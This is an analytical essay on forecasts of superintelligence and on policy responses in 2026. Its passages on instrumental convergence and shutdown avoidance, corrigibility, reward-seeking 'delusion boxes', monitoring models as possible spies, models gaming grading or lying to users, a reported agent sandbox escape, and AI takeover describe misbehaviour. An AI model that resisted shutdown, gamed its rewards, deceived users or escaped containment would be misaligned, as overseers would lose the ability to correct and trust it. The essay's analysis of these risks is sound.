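It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to produce an aligned model, partly by using AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In case that fails, developers also treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, restricting its access and monitoring what it does.

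The 2025 plan therefore addresses the failure that "From AGI to ASI" sets aside, but it mainly covers systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults. An ASI would be far more capable, and monitors that can follow an excellent engineer's plans might not be able to follow those of a system that outperforms tens of thousands of such engineers.

Fortune reports that the plan failed to convince some safety experts. Jack Clark of Anthropic, writing in Import AI (2025), praised DeepMind's honesty about misalignment, but compared the industry to a car maker that tells a customer its cars' strange behaviour is "a long-term research challenge".

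### What would a superintelligence want?

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents to pursue the same useful subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, whatever their final goals. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them if it has more computers, and can't prove any if someone shuts it down.

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and bring about one of nine other outcomes. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, shutdown comes first one time in ten. With 999 other outcomes, it comes first one time in a thousand. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. But developers don't choose goals at random, and they could train a system to accept shutdown, so the argument shows only that they can't expect a system to accept it by default.

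In 2022 DeepMind's alignment team assessed Yudkowsky's arguments that AGI would end in ruin. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports that members largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. They also tended to agree that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is "anti-natural", meaning it fits badly with pursuing goals. The summary adds that it would have been better to score the implications for risk separately, so the team's agreement doesn't mean that it shared Yudkowsky's pessimism.

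### Knowledge-seekers and oracles

One alternative to a reward-maximising agent is a knowledge-seeking agent, which Genewein and colleagues define as one that maximises information gain. Such an agent acts to improve its predictions. If it knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks both equally likely, a flip gives it one bit of information. It learns nothing from flipping a coin that it knows is fair, even though it can't predict the result.

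Laurent Orseau, one of the fourteen authors, helped develop this idea. In 2011 Mark Ring and Orseau imagined ideal agents with access to a "delusion box" that could alter what they observed. An agent that maximizes reward would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward. A knowledge-seeking agent wouldn't, because made-up observations teach it nothing about the world. It would still have reasons to gather resources, such as telescopes and computers, and to stay switched on, because both help it learn. It might also learn a lot from experiments that harm people.

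Another proposal is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Its answers can still affect the world, because people act on them. If an oracle predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. They may leave their money there if it predicts that the bank will survive, and the bank then does. Either forecast would be accurate, so training an oracle only for accuracy would not favor the harmless one.

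Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a remedy in 2017. In a random share of cases, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone until the outcome is known. Developers score the oracle only on those cases, so it can't improve its score by influencing people. This works for forecasts that someone can check later, but not for a request to design a drug, since nobody can test a design without looking at it.

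The greater difficulty is commercial, because a company with a safe oracle would have a strong incentive to turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools. Genewein and colleagues list better theories of non-agentic systems among their open research questions, but a theory wouldn't remove that incentive.

### How dangerous are the systems of 2026?

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

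If METR is right, each of the four paths would weaken the main thing keeping the risk low. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, is more alarmed. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

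"From AGI to ASI" cites iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal by Christiano and colleagues, as a possible way to keep systems aligned while they improve. A person splits a hard task into parts, copies of a model do the parts, and developers train a better model on the combined answer. This could work well if people can check each part, but a harmful plan might consist of parts that each look harmless.

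The two assessments are compatible because METR considered the models of July 2026, while Christiano considered the next three years. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double ten times in three years, from 27 hours to nearly 14 years of full-time work. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but even two or three more doublings would weaken a safety argument based on the models' limited ability.

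### From accidents to regulation

Genewein and colleagues describe how safety failures could slow progress. A serious accident or near miss changes public opinion, and then liability law and regulation. Governments require licences, tests or incident reports before a company may build a more capable system. The next step towards ASI could then become illegal or unprofitable, even if it remained technically possible.

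"From AGI to ASI" draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complicated system whose parts depend closely on each other, small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, so some accidents are bound to happen. The paper adds that the cause is often an organisation's decisions rather than one faulty part. It also presents the case against slowing down, which is that it could delay advances in medicine and climate science.

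The early stages of this process were visible in 2026. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. In early October, AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders at a conference in Berkeley discussed limiting how smart a language model could be. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) attributes the new urgency partly to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

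Public opinion also favours caution. AP-NORC titled its October 2026 poll of Americans *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Genewein and colleagues cite earlier research in which people supported regulation even when told it would delay benefits. But supporting a slowdown in a survey is easier than giving up a cheaper product or a new medicine.

### Why is it hard for rivals to slow down?

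The main force against a slowdown is competition between states and companies. Genewein and colleagues use Dafoe's argument that states tend to survive and expand when they adopt technologies that increase their wealth and power, and tend to lose influence when they refuse. Over time, this competition favors adoption whether or not the technology makes people's lives better. Strict rules in one country could also drive development to another.

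This account is persuasive for long periods, but it applies less to a pause of a year or two, which might be too short for anyone to fall far behind. States have also agreed to give up some weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a mixed example, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Such cases suggest that agreements are possible but need inspections to verify compliance.

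Distrust can prevent a slowdown even if every company wants one. Suppose a company values a joint slowdown at 4, racing while the others slow down at 3, a race between all of them at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If the others all slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better only if *p* is above two thirds. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement to slow down, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%. The company would therefore race, although it would prefer a joint slowdown. With the same preferences, it could decide to slow down if reliable inspections made it confident enough that the others would too.

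### What have companies offered?

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, as measured by perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories aren't left behind. OpenAI says that its pause in September had "a real competitive cost".

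Constantin also notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism fits the proposal so far, which doesn't yet prevent anyone from doing anything. It is too harsh on the principle, though, because a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a company that has none.

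Anthropic has made a smaller but more definite commitment. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he proposed principles for legislation and said Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). This wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

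A 14-day wait would set Anthropic back by less than 14 days, because its researchers could keep using the previous model. They would lose just over two days if the new model made them 20% faster, and seven if it doubled their speed. The six-week delay is longer, but six weeks of progress is only about 1.6 points on Epoch's trend of 14 points a year.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that a self-improving system might need six more generations to reach a critical level of ability, in which case the waits would total 84 days. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would bring the total to 12 to 18 months. That would be long enough for serious safety research, but only if the law also applied to Anthropic's competitors.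 Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step.

### What have governments done?

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this required common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify their risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Laboratories that distrust each other would need inspections of that kind. But many governments want more access to AI as well as more control over it. The summit's closing declaration also urged more investment in AI for poorer countries, and participants proposed shared pools of AI chips.

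Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading AI powers and two of the largest developers, even a stricter agreement would do little to reassure a company afraid of falling behind.

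In the United States, President Trump and some executives reached an agreement in September that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue developing AI at full speed.

American states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, or at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according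 to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these three laws limits how capable a model may become. Their main effect on the pace of progress could come later, because the reports they require may reveal near misses that companies would otherwise have kept secret. Those disclosures could start the process that Genewein and colleagues describe.

### Which paths would each limit affect?

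The effect of a limit depends partly on which path leads to superintelligence:

| Limit | More compute | New methods | Groups of agents | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Strong | Weak | Weak | Some, through fewer large experiments |
| Cap on each model's ability | Strong | Strong, if tests detect the gain | Weak | Some, through less capable AI researchers |
| Wait before new models do AI research | Weak | Some | Weak | Strong, if the wait is long |
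| Limits on data centres | Strong | Some | Strong | Some, through fewer chips |
| Incident reports and audits | Only if they lead to stricter rules | Same | Same | Same |

A cap on training compute would also become less restrictive every year. If algorithms need a third as much computation each year to get the same results, then after about two years a developer could match a training run ten times larger. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain the same limit on ability.

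Limits on data centres would worsen the shortages of money, chips and electricity that already make scaling difficult. They are the only limit in the table that would strongly restrict groups of agents. A company could obey a cap on each model's ability and still run a million copies, so even a cap at human level would leave the path through groups open. Perplexity wouldn't measure the growth of such a group, because a model's score stays the same however many copies are running.

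## How likely is superintelligence, and who disagrees?

Genewein and colleagues don't give a probability for superintelligence. They think, with low confidence, that AI is less likely to stop at human level than to level off before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. They also can't rule out an intelligence explosion, which would make the transition much faster. They conclude that reaching ASI within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed".

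A decade or two from 2026 is 2036 to 2046. In June 2026 Demis Hassabis expected AGI in "maybe 2030, plus or minus a year", as economics commentator James Pethokoukis reported in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. If AGI arrives in 2030, that leaves 6 to 16 years to get from AGI to ASI.

The June version contains the same sentence about a decade or two, although the authors later cut their estimate of growth in effective compute by a factor of ten. The forecast therefore seems to depend less on that estimate than on a general argument that AI wouldn't stop at human level.

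### Why wouldn't AI stop at human level?

Human ability isn't a natural limit for a computer, so something would have to stop AI from passing it. If individual models stopped improving, developers could still run more copies, organise them into groups and set them to work on better methods. Genewein and colleagues conclude that progress would end at exactly human level only if several bottlenecks turned out to be absolute barriers.

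The chance that all four paths fail depends on whether they would fail independently. If each has a 50% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. But suppose there is a 30% chance of a collapse in investment that would stop all four, and other, independent causes bring each path's total chance of failure to the same 50%. The chance that all four fail is then about 30%.

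A single bottleneck could stop progress on all four paths because they share some causes of failure. Without money for chips, developers couldn't train larger models, run more copies or give AI researchers enough computing power for experiments, and they would probably find new methods more slowly. A strict worldwide slowdown could have a similar effect.

Genewein and colleagues could reply that a collapse in investment would stop AI at whatever level it had reached, which would be human level only by coincidence. This is a good reply, but it doesn't work for three of the bottlenecks, which all come from AI's dependence on people. Models learn from human writing (the data wall), they learn human concepts (the abstraction barrier), and people judge their work (the Evaluation Problem). If these bottlenecks are serious, they would take effect near human level, and probably together. "From AGI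 to ASI" concedes that arguments like the abstraction barrier give some support to a stall there.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 show that AI can pass human level where a program can check the answers. If progress stalled in other areas, AI might be far ahead of people in mathematics and programming but roughly level with them in running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Such a system would have passed human level in some fields without being an ASI. The forecast in "From AGI to ASI" doesn't really cover this outcome, though the paper's remarks on jagged progress allow for it.

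The word "exactly" also makes the claim easier to defend, because AI is unlikely to stop at any precise level. It could stop anywhere between AGI and ASI, and the DeepMind paper doesn't say how much of that range counts as "weak ASI". Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". They point out that benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks, while people often show their intelligence when goals conflict and information is missing. If they are right, it would be more useful to forecast separately where each ability will level off.

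The forecast's first outcome, a plateau before AGI, has become harder to defend. The best models of late 2026 plausibly match the median person at computer work. Genewein and colleagues also describe this plateau as a failure to reach AI that benefits strongly from working in groups, and the swarm that produced the Navier–Stokes proof may already have benefited in this way. If AI has passed this point, the rest of the forecast implies that a fairly smooth passage to weak ASI is more likely than a halt.

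### Is "cannot be ruled out" any use to a planner?

"From AGI to ASI" concludes that ASI can't be ruled out, which would be true whether its chance were 1% or 60%. Suppose ASI would cost an unprepared country $200 billion, and preparation would prevent the loss. A $1 billion programme is worth its cost if the chance of ASI is above 0.5%, while a $50 billion programme needs a chance above 25%. The paper's conclusion is probably enough to justify the first programme, but it doesn't settle whether the second is worth funding.

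"From AGI to ASI" mostly recommends inexpensive measures: better benchmarks, more forecasting research and a varied set of scenarios, with indicators that would show early which scenario is coming true. It doesn't give a single number because small differences in growth rates become enormous over time, and it warns that a median forecast may therefore not help much with decisions. But a government would learn more from even a wide range of probabilities, such as 10% to 70% by 2046, than from a statement that the possibility of superintelligence can't easily be dismissed.

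The conclusion is also hard to disprove. Even if nobody has built an ASI by 2046, it could still have been right not to dismiss the possibility in 2026. The argument against a stall is easier to test. If effective compute grew another 1,000-fold but models stayed near human level on most tasks, and a million copies working together achieved no more than a thousand did, that would be strong evidence against a smooth passage to ASI.

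### Do capabilities or institutions set the pace?

In their introduction, Genewein and colleagues mention the possibility that AGI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. The view they cite, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), allows for larger effects, since it counts electricity as normal too. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

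The view is mainly about what happens after a model exists, so a much better model wouldn't refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that readers who moved towards their position because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a new research organisation. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects on society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast models improve.

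Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. They take both seriously themselves. In their view, many AI company leaders take only the potential seriously, for example when they predict a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's strongest critics in the same group, because these critics also expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and want technology to fit existing professions and rules.

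Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Suppose a new drug takes two years to discover and eight years to test and approve. An AI that discovered it instantly would cut the total only from ten years to eight, while halving the time for testing and approval would cut it to six. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations and reformed regulators could make testing faster, whereas many sceptics stop after pointing out that trials are the bottleneck.

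Much of this is compatible with the forecast in "From AGI to ASI", which is about what AI will be able to do. A laboratory could build an ASI while hospitals and courts took decades to use it. The two sides disagree more about Cognitive Industrialization. Genewein and colleagues think that falling prices alone make it highly plausible. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a hospital might have almost free diagnoses and still take years to change its procedures, staff training and rules on liability for mistakes. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that work only people can do would become an economic bottleneck, but say this would increase the pressure to automate it.

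Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. AI research contains both kinds of task, so the chasm directly affects the chance of ASI. If it lasts, AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code while people still chose what to investigate, and the pace of self-improvement would still be limited by their decisions.

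### How soon do other forecasters expect it?

The best-known forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. Kokotajlo also worries about how such systems would behave. In an interview quoted in *Prospect* magazine, he described cases in which current systems seemed to be lying to their users.

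The title gives the scenario's most likely date, which can differ from the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in each later year, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. In late 2025 Kokotajlo estimated that AGI would arrive around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

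Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that events have since moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continued, the superintelligence that the scenario puts at the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. This extrapolation is risky because AI research in the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027. If that acceleration doesn't happen, the gap between the scenario and reality will grow quickly.

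Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, has moved towards the faster forecasts. He earlier suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 on the Limitless Podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The definitions in "From AGI to ASI" would place a system at that level between AGI and ASI.

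AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind. That progress is good evidence about AI research only if the two fields are alike. The chasm Kapoor and colleagues describe is a reason to doubt that they are, since a new training method is harder to check than a proof.

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

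*AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives part of the reasoning behind longer timelines. It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed much more than extra horsepower. Farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at about the same time, and each change made the others more useful. Very intelligent AI would similarly be one part of a larger economic transition. This resembles the argument from institutions, but Erdil still expects full automation, a far larger change than most people are planning for.

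If the podcast's title reflected Erdil's view at the time, he has moved his date from about 2055 to 2040 in a year and a half, though AGI and full automation may not mean quite the same thing. Patel and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest, since Erdil still gives a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who made their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagree with Genewein and colleagues mainly about what would happen once superintelligence existed. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the same position in *The Problem*, which calls human extinction "the default outcome" unless governments halt development. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon.

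The LessWrong essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* summarises part of the argument. Developers reward a model for what it does in training, but some choices never come up there. For example, they can't reward a model for declining to replace people with obedient puppets, because it has no way to replace people during training. A model might therefore follow instructions at first and later pursue any of a huge number of other goals. On this argument, disaster is likely because people wouldn't survive most of those goals.

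The essay accepts part of this but argues that it doesn't justify so much confidence. In one of its hopeful scenarios, developers make a reliably aligned AI that can replace human researchers, and that AI solves the remaining problems before anyone builds something much more capable. This looks possible if people can check a system near their own level, but an intelligence explosion might leave very little time between the first such system and the first ASI.

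Counting possible goals is also a poor way to estimate probability, because training favours some goals over others. Most possible arrangements of a car's parts don't drive, but most cars do, because engineers choose and test the arrangement. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that engineers can crash a car and build another, while people might not survive a failed superintelligence. Their case is strongest if the important failures appear only once a system is too powerful to correct.

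Genewein and colleagues avoid this dispute by assuming that people will largely solve alignment. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a smooth transition from AGI to ASI is the most dangerous outcome in the forecast, and it would be better if progress plateaued before AGI.

### Whose forecasts have been more accurate?

Todd scored forecasts against the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that most people had expected too little. The general public did worst, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

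| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
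| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came about 28 years before the forecast date. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, became one of the few people to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

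Todd attributes part of the error to the choice of trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. Another mistake was expecting benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of points each year. If a score has just gone from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 10% three years later, while doubling every year gives 32%.

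Most of these questions are about capabilities, so the answers can't settle the dispute over institutions. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. This fits the view of AI as a normal technology, but AI companies' revenue fits it less well. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, so customers were buying AI faster than in one of the most aggressive scenarios. But companies can buy AI long before they reorganise their work around it.

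Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so isn't a neutral judge. The results are still fairly convincing because they include specific numbers and the forecasts Todd got wrong, most of which were too cautious. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and by September four of the five it had settled were wrong. These included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. The correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions are too few to give a useful success rate, and marking each as right or wrong doesn't show how late an event was. Todd suggests assuming that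 what company leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months.

Applying the same correction to Hassabis's forecast would put AGI between 2030 and 2038. But Todd's rule comes from short-term forecasts, and errors over longer periods can be much larger. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records that in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965, I. J. Good thought people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. These examples show that leading experts can be decades too early, but the archive leaves out successful predictions, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

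People who extended the fast trend have therefore been more accurate recently than those who expected it to slow down. That is a good reason to trust their forecasts for the next year or two, but a much weaker one for 2036 or 2046, because someone who always extends the current trend will be right until the trend changes.

### How have researchers received the paper?

Researchers seem to have published little detailed criticism of "From AGI to ASI" in its first six months, perhaps partly because the paper presents its main claims as open questions, which leaves critics little to refute. The lack of criticism isn't evidence that researchers agree with the paper. Most of the response has come from journalists, newsletter writers and companies, and the most substantial objection in that response is ArXivIQ's complaint about the alignment assumption.

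Pethokoukis, who favours faster technological progress, values the paper because it maps the possibilities without claiming to know which will happen. But in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, he is suspicious of the authors' warning that ASI isn't certain to be able to cure ageing, upload human brains or build Dyson spheres (structures that capture a star's energy). He thinks the choice of examples suggests that they may believe ASI could well do such things, and he points out that Hassabis has talked about mining asteroids and solving nuclear fusion. The passage doesn't support this reading, since the authors say only that these feats are uncertain. Hassabis's optimism is better evidence of Google DeepMind's hopes than of the authors' views.

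Some of the most relevant academic criticism appeared a month before the paper, in work by Fletcher and Khan. They accept that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is useful for building theories, but object that it leaves out governance, legitimacy and limited resources. An agent could score very highly on it and still be unable to work within real institutions, because it had no permission to act or cost too much to run. Genewein and colleagues do discuss costs and regulation, but as bottlenecks on the way to ASI. Fletcher and Khan would start by asking which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence at scale.
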